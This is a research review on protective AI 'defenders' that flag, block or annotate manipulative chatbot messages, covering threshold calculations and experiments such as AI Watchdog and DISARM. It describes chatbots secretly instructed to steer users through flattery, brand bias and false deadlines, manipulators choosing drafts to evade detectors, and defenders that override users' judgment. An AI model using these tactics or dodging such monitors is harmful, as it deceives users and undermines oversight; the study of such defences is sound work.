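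Suppose a message has probability p of being manipulative, and flagging it prevents 40 units of harm if it is and causes 1 unit if it isn't. The expected gain from flagging is 40p − (1 − p), or 41p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/41, or about 2.4 percent. A block stops manipulation more reliably, so suppose it prevents 100 units of harm but causes 50 when it stops an honest message. Its expected gain is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50, which is positive when p is above 1/3. In general, an intervention that prevents B units of harm when right and causes C units when wrong has a positive expected gain when p is above C/(B + C).

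A block can have a positive average gain and still be a worse choice than a flag. At p = 40 percent, a block gains 10 units on average and a flag gains 15.4. The block is better only when 150p − 50 is greater than 41p − 1, or when p is above 49/109 (about 45 percent).

For the 67 marked messages, p is 27 percent on average. Flagging them all prevents 18 × 40 = 720 units of harm and causes 49, a net gain of 671. Blocking them all prevents 1,800 and causes 49 × 50 = 2,450, a net loss of 650. The detector is therefore accurate enough to justify flagging the messages but not blocking them. It is still useful, because flagging all 1,000 messages without a detector would cause 980 units of harm and prevent only 800.

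The defender can block some of the 67 messages and flag the rest. Suppose its scores single out 12 messages, of which 10 are manipulative. Blocking those 12 gains 900 units, and flagging the other 55, of which 8 are manipulative, gains another 273. The total is 1,173, compared with 671 for flagging all 67.

This only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning about 80 percent of the messages scored at 80 percent really are manipulative. Some evidence comes from versions of Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles lie to the others. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), when GPT-4.1 or a DeepSeek model was at least 95 percent confident that a statement was deceptive, it was right at least 99 percent of the time. A Llama model was less dependable at high confidence. In *WOLF* (2025), the models' suspicion scores hardly separated deceivers from honest players. A deceptive case scored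 higher than an honest one only 55 to 58 percent of the time, and always answering "50 percent" would have done slightly better on a standard measure of accuracy.

Lying is also much more common in Werewolf than in most people's messages. A score well calibrated in the game would probably overstate the risk in an ordinary inbox, so the defender would have to adjust it to the setting.

### Escalating with confidence and stakes

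The calculation suggests that the defender should use stronger interventions as it becomes more confident and as the possible harm grows. A defender that is already confident can therefore skip the milder steps.

Higher stakes lower the threshold only if they raise the harm of manipulation by a larger factor than the harm of a false alarm. If manipulation does ten times as much harm and false alarms do the same harm as before, a block beats a flag when p is above about 7.6 percent, and blocking all 67 marked messages becomes the better choice. If false alarms also do ten times as much harm, the thresholds stay the same. For example, a $10,000 payment might go to a fraudster, but it might also be a deposit on a house that another buyer wants. Wrongly blocking the deposit could lose the buyer the house.

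Xu and colleagues gave their models a graded choice of this kind. The models could let the conversation continue, tell the user to verify something, warn the user or stop the conversation, but their choices didn't always follow from their diagnoses. When GPT-4o read finished transcripts of scams that relied on too little verification, it named the right problem in 38 of 60 but let all 60 continue. It also named a problem in all 60 legitimate conversations, so its diagnoses gave little reason to act. Developers could set the thresholds outside the model, which would at least make them visible, but applying them would still depend on the model's estimate of p.

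A more basic objection is that the calculation treats a person's freedom to choose as a quantity to weigh against others. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are "side constraints" that limit what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, rather than factors to weigh against those results. On that view, the formula should not assign 50 units, or any other number, to a mistaken block. If a competent adult wants to read the broker's pitch, the defender may not stop them, even if stopping them would prevent more harm on average. Sharma and colleagues raise a related worry that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering them, even when the aim is good.

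The usual reply is that a rule against overriding informed choices also has to deal with uncertainty. If the defender may never risk overriding an informed choice, it can't stop a payment that is 99 percent likely to be fraud. Someone who accepts a 1 percent risk but not a 50 percent risk is using a threshold between the two.

That reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A threshold based on respect for the user need not fall as the expected savings rise, and a person's consent can matter more than any amount saved. The best way to combine the two views is probably to use the constraint to limit which interventions are available and the calculation to choose among them. A user might permit flags everywhere and blocks only on payments above $5,000. The defender would then calculate within those limits, ideally using weights the user had set, because a brokerage and its customer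 would value a lost sale very differently.

### Whether a defender can recognise what an equal can write

All of this assumes that the defender can estimate p, and a skilled manipulator will try to keep that estimate low. In an online discussion, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. To choose a message, the manipulator has to predict that it will make the reader do something for reasons the reader would not endorse. A defender with similar abilities can make the same prediction and warn the reader. The argument is clearest when the manipulator writes many drafts and sends the one it expects to work best, because an equally capable defender would predict much the same effect from that draft.

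Christiano acknowledged that the defender is at a disadvantage in one respect, because it must stop every attack while the manipulator needs only one to work. He thought other safeguards could make up for this. For example, people who want someone's attention could put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that they would be penalized for an attack even if the defender noticed it only afterwards.

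Wachowiak and colleagues tested defenders of different strengths in simulations where language models also played the users. Manipulators reached their hidden goal in 34.7 percent of conversations without a defender. That fell to 13.5 percent with a defender no more capable than the simulated user and much weaker than the manipulator, and to 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. The weaker defender therefore gave most of the protection that the stronger one did, which is better than Christiano's argument requires.

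There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Telling the simulated users to be sceptical worked about as well as some of the defenders, so part of the benefit may have come from general wariness rather than from recognising manipulation. The manipulators also never saw the defender's advice, and in many of the choices, the defender could work out which option was better, such as which job candidate had the stronger profile.

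Subtler manipulation is harder to catch. In simulations by Pi and colleagues, the detector gave lower manipulation scores to assistants that planned their strategy in advance than to those that improvised, yet users accepted the planners' recommendations far more often (36 percent of the time versus 6 percent in the longer conversations).

The belief-change experiment is another partial test, because GPT-4o was both the persuader and the best predictor, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.46 with the actual results. This doesn't refute Christiano, since the persuader wasn't choosing its messages by forecasting their effects and may have had no more information than the predictor. But it suggests a gap in the argument, because a company that tries a thousand sales pitches on real customers can learn which ones work without understanding why. A defender with the same model but without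 the sales records would be equally sophisticated but have much less information.

Dai raised a harder case, in which an AI attacker imitates a sincere person having a normal conversation about philosophy or ethics. It chooses each remark to lead the other person, perhaps over a very long period, to adopt a particular ideology and spread it to friends. Its argument may contain a philosophical error that neither the person nor their defender can detect unless they already know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth on such questions. Dai asked Christiano for an example of what the defender might say on seeing such a message. Dai also worried that filters trained to suspect unusual opinions would end up steering how people reason together.

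Research on deceptive text partly supports Dai. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested models on arguments in which writers defended claims they didn't believe, which separated deception from factual error. Detectors that had done well on other datasets performed near chance on these arguments. Language models tended to classify most of the texts as truthful and relied on signs such as factual accuracy.

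Christiano answered that the defender could judge the effects of a remark without judging whether the speaker is sincere. If the attacker keeps choosing remarks that favour one conclusion, the defender should eventually notice that the listener's errors all lean the same way, and could then treat further remarks in that direction as especially harmful.

He conceded that this has a limit. Suppose the attacker drafts ten natural replies each time and sends the one that most favours its conclusion. The defender sees only the reply that arrives. It can tell that this reply favours the conclusion more than another would, but it can't tell whether the replies do so more often than they would in an honest discussion. A sincere believer who always gave their best arguments would produce much the same pattern.

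The defender could draft its own ten replies for comparison, but it would have to know what an honest speaker in that position knows. Christiano thought the problem could arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the user and their defender don't, or when the user wants to defer to a process that involves other people. That still covers many conversations, since people often seek advice from someone who knows something they don't.

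## Flagging a message as manipulative

A defender can flag a message even when unsure whether it is manipulative. The earlier threshold of about 2.4 percent was based on the assumption that users treat a flag as a reason to look again. If they instead dismiss every flagged message, a flag works much like a block, and a false alarm makes them miss an honest offer.

### How a flag could work

A flag could draw a user's attention to a claim worth checking, even if the flag itself supplies no facts. For example, a user who sees "possible pressure tactic" beside a broker's message about a closing date may look for the date in the prospectus and find that there isn't one.

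The flag could also lower the user's trust in the broker, so that they discount everything the broker writes, including accurate figures on past returns. Or the user could close the window simply because a warning appeared.

Each of these would reduce purchases of the expensive fund, so a fall in purchases can't show which one caused it. False alarms can distinguish users who reread from users who obey, as in the earlier example of 100 flagged offers. A user who has lost trust in the broker will also doubt its unflagged messages.

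### The AI Watchdog experiment

The closest test of a flag in a live conversation is the cartoon dog that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built. In their experiment, 150 US adults did two tasks with a chatbot running on GPT-4o: planning a week in Paris and researching the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. Five times in each task, the script had the chatbot use a "dark pattern", a term from interface design for a manipulative tactic:

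- Sycophancy: the chatbot paid an empty compliment before making a suggestion.
- Brand bias: it described one option warmly and at length, and gave the other a single flat sentence.
- Anthropomorphization: it claimed a human memory or sensation, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- Sneaking: it brought in a topic the participant had never raised, as though it followed from their question.
- Harmful generation: it encouraged something unwise, such as putting client names in the presentation.

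Participants made a choice after each tactic, so each participant faced ten decisions that the chatbot tried to steer. In one, the chatbot favoured a Paris hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30, including a control group with no protection. Two groups received "prebunking", which means teaching people about manipulative tactics beforehand. One of these groups read a briefing on the five tactics, and the other also drafted a manipulative message. For the remaining two groups, the dog barked during the conversation whenever the classifier detected a tactic. It named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the exchange, without recommending a choice. One group could dismiss this warning at once, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

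| Group | Steered decisions that went the chatbot's way | Manipulative messages that participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Dismissible warning | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning with a required reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect on decisions. People in that group followed the chatbot in about 5.4 of their ten steered decisions, compared with 7.2 in the control group. The share choosing the worse hotel fell from 50 percent to 13 percent.

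Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the required reply would protect people best. Its 63.0 percent did not differ significantly from either the control group's result or 53.7 percent. The experiment therefore showed no sign that the extra effort helped, but it didn't establish that it did harm.

With only 30 people per group, the 18-point drop has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. Both briefing groups had drops of about 12 points that narrowly missed significance, and a larger experiment might find that briefings work too. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants didn't have to pay for the hotel.

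Following the chatbot also wasn't always a mistake. In eight of the ten decisions, participants accepted or declined a suggestion, and a suggestion can be good even if it comes with an empty compliment. The hotel decision is better evidence because participants could check the ratings and prices themselves. The figures also cover only steered decisions, so they can't show whether people rejected good advice after the dog's false alarms.

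### Resisting without noticing

Participants could click an icon to report any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never reported a manipulative message. At the end, they rated how present manipulation had been on a scale from 1 to 7, and the groups did not differ significantly. The group with the dismissible warning had the lowest average, 3.1, compared with 3.5 in the control group. The warning had changed people's choices, but it had no measurable effect on what they recognised as manipulation.

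Across the tactics as well, recognizing manipulation did not always mean resisting it. Participants reported the chatbot's claims to have human memories more often than any other tactic, 14 percent of the time, yet went along with 73 percent of the suggestions that accompanied them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an earlier shopping experiment in which people who noticed that an assistant was steering them still often picked the promoted option.

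One explanation is that the icon is a poor measure of recognition, since someone whose dog has just barked at a message has little reason to report it too. But this doesn't explain why participants in the dismissible group rated manipulation below the midpoint of the scale at the end, when the dog had barked at an average of about 13 of their 28 replies. Perhaps they didn't believe the warnings, or saw the flagged replies as ordinary salesmanship.

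The researchers suggest that a warning that needs no reply may work through fast, intuitive thinking, while writing a reply uses up attention people need to examine the message. They did not measure attention or effort, so this is a guess.

The experiment didn't measure enough to show whether these participants used their own judgment. One person might avoid the hotel because the dog barked, which would be obedience. Another might compare the ratings after the bark and find the other hotel better. That person would have exercised judgment, even if they never thought of the episode as manipulation and so reported no awareness of it. A record of who opened the hotel listings would help to distinguish the two cases.

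Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a monitor that reframes a chatbot's words as the user reads them is "a second layer of persuasion operating on the first", and that a company with bad incentives could use the same design to steer people. They want independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot. They also found that participants with more trust in AI followed the steering more often and reported less awareness of it. The correlation between trust and following the steering was weak (0.22), and the researchers measured trust only after the tasks, but a monitor that collected such data could be used to identify the users who are easiest to influence.

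### Labels for sponsorship and AI authorship

More familiar labels have done less well. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In this group, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent of people who used the same persuasive chatbot without labels. The difference was not statistically significant.

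The labels may have had an effect, since the margins of error allow for a reduction of about 12 points as well as for none. The dog's true effect could be as small as 8 points, so the two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest.

Salvi and colleagues think participants may have noticed that a book was sponsored without connecting this to what the chatbot was telling them. When the researchers later revealed the steering in full, the share of people keeping their book instead of taking a dollar fell by 5 points in the labelled group, about as much as in the groups without labels. Participants in the labelled group apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels, which gives some support to this explanation.

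The labels also covered only part of the problem. Conversations most often ended with a sponsored book when the chatbot had raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly, and those descriptions carried no label. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Labels that identify a message as AI-written do even less to reduce persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who each read a GPT-4o message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it,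 but the label made no significant difference to how much their views changed.

Some earlier studies suggest the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. Gallegos and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring support before and after the message.

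Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested that kind of notice on 1,500 UK adults, who each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new, as at least 98 percent of people in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

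A third group saw the same label and a notice that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion and to hide this aim. The notice also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. In this group, support rose by only 6.3 points.

Unlike the label "AI-generated", the fuller notice revealed what the speaker was trying to do, which helps to explain why the other labels had so little effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the notice only as a whole, so they can't tell which part of it worked. They also caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

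A defender would find it hard to produce the same notice. The researchers had written the chatbot's instructions, but a defender usually has to infer the aim from the conversation and may get it wrong.

The notice may also have made good arguments less persuasive. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence, and the notice reduced its estimated persuasive effect on all 60 policies, which looks like a general loss of trust in the source. But people who saw the notice reported arguing back more in their own minds and wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

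### What people infer from a missing flag

Social media platforms have used warning labels on false news for years, and the evidence for these labels is much better. Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combines 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. It reports that the labels worked even on people who doubted the fact-checkers behind them, so deference to a trusted authority can't fully explain the effect.

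In those experiments, a high proportion of the false posts had labels. On a real platform most have none, because writing false posts is much quicker than checking them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how readers judge the posts without labels. They showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines were tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". These participants rated the tagged headlines as somewhat less accurate than the control group did, and the untagged ones, including the false ones, as somewhat more accurate.

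The inference behind this can be rational. Suppose that 50 of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers never make mistakes and tag every false headline they check. A reader who thinks they check 40 percent of headlines will expect 20 of the 50 false ones to have a tag. That leaves 80 untagged headlines, of which 50 are true, so the reader should consider an untagged headline 62.5 percent likely to be true. If fact-checkers actually check only 5 percent, the correct figure is about 51 percent, and the reader's mistake is overestimating how much they check.

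In a second study, with 1,568 participants, Pennycook and colleagues found the same pattern in what people would consider sharing. The effect disappeared when some true headlines had a "TRUE" tag, which gave readers less reason to think that an untagged headline had passed a check.

That remedy is hard to apply to a defender, which reads every message. An unflagged message has passed its check, so users are right to be somewhat reassured. How reassured they should be depends on how much the defender misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 20 of them manipulative, the detector that caught 18 leaves 933 messages unflagged, and only 2 of these (0.2 percent) are manipulative. With the yes-or-no detector that missed 73 percent of malicious assistants, about 15 of 993 unflagged messages (1.5 percent) would be manipulative, barely better than the 2 percent among all messages. Skilled manipulators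 also try to avoid flags, so a missing flag is least reassuring for the most dangerous messages.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a similar side effect for images. Labels on AI-generated images made people more susceptible to false claims illustrated with ordinary, unlabelled pictures. They also reduced belief in true claims illustrated with AI-generated images. Participants seem to have used the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, although it only indicated that the picture was AI-generated. An earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no such spillover to unlabelled content, so the effect may depend on the medium.

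*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises an experiment in which a general warning about misinformation also made true news seem less accurate, while labels on particular headlines did more to reduce belief in false news. A protective AI would therefore probably do better to flag a specific sentence, such as one claiming a deadline tonight, than to show a permanent banner reading "this chatbot may try to influence you".

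### What happens when warnings repeat

Participants in the Watchdog experiment used the dog for less than an hour, and research on computer security suggests that the dog would lose some of its effect over time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments to study habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition. People paid less attention to warnings they had seen repeatedly, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline.

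The dog, by contrast, barks the same way each time so that users learn what a bark means. This makes the first few warnings easy to understand but may make later ones easier to ignore.

Timing also matters. Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues found in *More Harm Than Good?* (2016) that people disregarded security messages much more when they interrupted another task than when they came at a quieter moment. The defender has to interrupt a user who is about to pay a manipulator, but it could hold a less urgent flag until the user has finished typing.

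Users can also learn from experience to ignore warnings, which is sensible where manipulation is rare, because most warnings would be false alarms. Changing how the warnings look would then hide the problem of false alarms without solving it.

Showing fewer flags may therefore protect people better. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 67 messages, of which 18 were manipulative. Suppose users are so used to flags that they look closely at only one flagged message in four. They will examine about 4 or 5 of the manipulative ones. If the defender instead flags only the 12 most suspicious messages, 10 of which are manipulative, and users look closely at three in four, they will examine 7 or 8. These response rates are invented, but they illustrate why a 2.4 percent threshold may be too low. The original calculation ignored how each flag affects users' responses to later ones.

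### Obeying a flag that is wrong

Some users ignore correct flags, and others follow incorrect ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact checks from ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but called 4 of the true ones false and was unsure about 13. Current models would do better, so the study is more useful as evidence of how people react to mistakes than of how accurate AI fact checks are.

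Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 percentage points when ChatGPT labeled them false. Belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when its verdict was uncertain, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as partial support. Overall, the AI fact checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact checks improved it by 18 points.

The drop of 12.75 points means that a wrong verdict changed roughly one judgment in eight. Most people kept the view they would have held anyway, but those who changed their minds went from a correct belief to a mistaken one. These fact checks also came with some explanation, so DeVerna and colleagues did not measure how people would react to a flag alone.

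Flags from an AI may be more influential than flags from other sources. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings about false news attributed to different sources, including AI, fact-checkers and the platform. The AI warnings were slightly more effective overall. Participants' trust in news organisations affected how they responded to the other warnings, but had no significant effect on their response to the AI warnings. Warnings from an AI may therefore persuade people who would dismiss a fact-checker, but could also mislead them when the AI is wrong.

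Adding an explanation doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people rated news headlines before and after reading misleading explanations from an AI. Their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower with the explanations than without feedback. A defender that a manipulator has taken over could therefore leave the user worse off than having no defender.

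These experiments suggest that the freedom to ignore a flag, which the options account relies on, does not protect everyone. A flag replaces a user's judgment when the user acts differently because of it and has no practical way to check whether it is right.

Whether a flag helps the user depends on the message as much as on the flag. The ratings and prices of the two Paris hotels were easy to look up, so a flag could prompt the user to check them in a minute. The broker's invented deadline is also fairly easy to check. But if a defender flags a friend's moral argument as manipulative, the user can't look up whether the friend is sincere. They can only trust the defender or ignore it, and either way the flag hasn't helped them judge the argument for themselves.

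### Flags about the user's own experience

Some warnings also tell users how to interpret their own reactions to a message. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, object to doing this to people who find long conversations with chatbots meaningful. They accept that companies exploit emotional attachment and that some users come to serious harm, but they argue that regulators and companies treat everyone who values such conversations as confused without showing that they are. Many neurodivergent users, for example, know what a chatbot is and find that talking to one suits the way they think.

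Bye and Kuhlmann distinguish warnings about how a system behaves from warnings that override a user's perception. If a chatbot writes that it still remembers the smell of bread in Paris, a flag reading "this chatbot has never been to Paris" describes the chatbot and lets the user decide how much that matters. "You are becoming too attached" is a claim about the user, who usually has better evidence about this than the defender does. The dog's warning about flattery falls in between, because calling a compliment hollow also suggests that the user was wrong to enjoy it.

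People are often wrong about whether someone is influencing them. In the e-book experiment, only 22 percent of the people whom the persuasive chatbot steered noticed any bias when there were no labels, so a user's sincere report that nobody is steering them is weak evidence. But those shoppers were mistaken about the chatbot's hidden instructions. They could still be right about whether they enjoyed the conversation or wanted the book. This evidence justifies flags about what the other side is doing, but gives much less support to flags about what the user ought to feel.

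Bye and Kuhlmann also identify a risk in such warnings. An institution that presumes users are confused can treat their disagreement as further proof of confusion. A defender could make the same mistake by taking every dismissed flag as a sign that the manipulation was working. Each disagreement would make it more confident that the user was being manipulated, and the user would have no way to correct it.

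## Adding context about the source, tactic or facts

Context can give users information that a bare flag leaves out about the speaker, the method of persuasion or the subject under discussion.

### Three kinds of context

The table shows what each kind might look like beside the broker's pitch for the expensive fund.

| Kind of context | What the user might read | What the defender has to know | How the user can check it |
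|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "The brokerage runs this chatbot and earns more if you choose this fund." | Who runs the chatbot and how they make money | Look up the brokerage's fees |
| Tactic | "'Closes tonight' is a time limit, a common way to hurry a decision." | Only the message | Reread the quoted words |
| Facts | "This fund charges 1.8 percent a year. The others charge 0.2 and 0.5. The prospectus gives no closing date." | Reliable information from outside the conversation | Open the prospectus |

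Context about the tactic is the easiest to produce, but it can mislead even when it is accurate. If the fund really did close tonight, a notice that the pitch uses a time limit could make the user doubt a real deadline. Context about the source gives the user a reason to discount the pitch but doesn't show by how much, since a broker on commission may still be recommending the best fund. Only facts about the fund bear directly on whether to buy it.

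Context about a source can also backfire when the source supplies it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive inflated their figures more than those who didn't, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough. A disclosure from a protective AI may not embolden the adviser in the same way, but the user still has to guess how much to discount.

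### The DISARM experiment

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested source and tactic context together in a live conversation. They first interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype. These people read the short tags under messages but rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, which they found overwhelming. The final interface, called DISARM, therefore presents its information in layers:

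1. After the chatbot's third reply, a compulsory notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the type of pressure in that reply: emotional, cognitive or social. A short tutorial follows.
2. A small tag naming the type of pressure appears under every reply that used a manipulative tactic, including the earlier ones.
3. Clicking a reply highlights the relevant words, names the specific tactic and explains in a sentence how it may be working on the reader.
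4. The same view describes the hidden incentive that the tactic may serve.
5. A running summary, laid out like a nutrition label, shows the share of replies that used a tactic, an overall level of influence, and the tactics and incentives so far. It stays folded in a corner until the user opens it, and appears in full at the end.

In the broker example, DISARM might highlight the word "tonight", label the tactic as scarcity and suggest that the chatbot has something to sell. It would not mention the 1.8 percent fee, because DISARM adds no facts about the subject.

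The experiment involved 488 US adults, 238 of whom had DISARM. They first rated how true they thought eight statements were, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes," on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then chose a topic from a shortlist based on the statements they had rated lowest for truth and confidence, and exchanged at least seven messages about it with a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments for a person asking about money. Afterwards, participants again rated the statement their topic was based on.

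Belief in the statement rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent smaller increase. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. Participants' confidence in their ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups, so DISARM did not make people less sure of what they thought.

A smaller shift means less influence, but not necessarily a more accurate belief. Some of the statements were quite reasonable, such as the claim that AI can help with decision making, and a participant who came to agree with one may have been right to do so.

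DISARM also lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, trust in its good intentions averaged 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without, and ratings of how ethical it was averaged 2.8 with DISARM and 4.6 without. Intentions to act on its advice differed less, averaging 3.2 with DISARM and 4.2 without. After everyone learned the chatbot's hidden aim, participants who had not had DISARM still averaged 3.6 for acting on the advice. This was higher than the DISARM group's average of 3.2 before the disclosure, which suggests that context works better during a conversation than after it.

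Some of the distrust spread to other systems. Agreement that AI assistants in general have users' interests in mind fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in the DISARM group and barely changed in the other group.

### How users pushed back

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from the DISARM group into 16 strategies, which they grouped into five categories. A message could belong to more than one.

- 40.5 percent showed no resistance and simply continued the conversation.
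- 28.4 percent disputed the content, for example by asking for citations or explaining why a suggestion didn't suit the user's situation.
- 24.0 percent tried to redirect the chatbot by refusing a suggestion, asking for specifics or requesting other options.
- 7.0 percent expressed doubt, unease or anger.
- 4.6 percent challenged the chatbot's motives.

Participants sent about eight messages each, three of them before the first notice, so the first figure probably overstates how often people went along after being warned. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), but this may be because people who are hard to persuade argue more. Challenging the chatbot's motives had no reliable link with the direction of the change. The researchers didn't classify messages from the group without DISARM, so they can't tell whether the interface made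 people push back more often.

### What the design could not test

DISARM used information that a real defender would lack. Before each reply, the chatbot chose which tactic and incentive to use, if any, and the interface displayed that choice. When Smith and colleagues labeled 100 replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately. A language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 78 percent reduction is therefore evidence of what context can do when the labels are almost always right.

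No participant talked to an honest adviser, so distrust was always appropriate. If DISARM wrongly tagged an honest chatbot, users might reread the highlighted words and find nothing wrong with them. Or they might discount good advice as heavily as they discounted bad advice, and lose most of its benefit. Testing the same tags on an honest chatbot would show which happens.

The researchers tested the interface as a whole, so the compulsory notice alone might account for most of the effect. AI Watchdog's bark also named a tactic, but not a motive, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show what naming the motive added. Participants who had just read a warning about manipulation had a reason to report that the manipulation hadn't worked on them. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, so the study couldn't measure whether DISARM would lead people to end the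 conversation, which may be the safest response to a manipulative chatbot.

### How Community Notes selects a note

DISARM shows the user one system's account of a message. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, relies on many people instead. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then selects which notes everyone sees.

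A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so the algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out the formula it uses to predict each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, both on a single scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings. The note's own helpfulness is i_n, which has to be high enough for the note to appear. The algorithm fits these values to all the ratings, but penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n. It therefore attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoints, and only the rest to the note itself.

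An invented example without the penalties shows the effect. Two notes are rated by the same 100 equally generous people, 80 on the left (f_u = −1) and 20 on the right (f_u = +1). A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one as 0, and μ is 0.5. Everyone on the left approves of the first note and everyone on the right rejects it. A slant of −0.5 explains every rating, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the note's helpfulness is zero even though 80 percent approved. For the second note, 70 percent of each camp approves. Slant explains none of the difference in ratings, and the note's helpfulness is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, higher than the first note's despite less overall support.

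Only 10 percent of the 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024 ever appeared, and 30.2 percent of those later disappeared as more ratings came in. Chuai and his co-authors found that once a note was visible, raters who shared its writer's viewpoint became more supportive and those with opposing views became more negative.

Agreement also depends on who chooses to rate what. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated 2,000 notes and 2,000 raters. When raters mostly rated notes from their own side, the algorithm more often suppressed helpful notes and let unhelpful ones through.

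### Effects on sharing, and delays

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) took 6,757 posts from spring 2023 that received a note and compared each with a weighted average of posts that had spread in a similar way but whose proposed notes never appeared. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46.1 percent fewer reposts and 13.5 percent fewer views than expected. When activity before the note is included, total reposts fell by only 11.6 percent and total views by 5.5 percent.

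A note's effect depends largely on how quickly it appears. Notes that appeared within about 12 hours were associated with a 24.9 percent drop in total reposts, compared with 0.1 percent for notes that took more than 47 hours. Posts with these late notes also gained 13.6 percent more new views than expected, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had stopped reading. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the posts that got a helpful note waited more than 15.3 hours for the first one, and at that speed a note on the broker's deadline would arrive the next morning.

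*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate estimate that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average. None of these figures measures belief. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people may stop sharing a post in public and still agree with it.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but that only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement and admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. A year later, the number of notes reaching the public each day had risen by 86 percent.

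Miller and colleagues, who work at X, report that an AI writer built by their team wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 percent of those that reached the public. It also helps with delays, since its note came first 60 percent of the time when it and another writer both proposed one on the same post.

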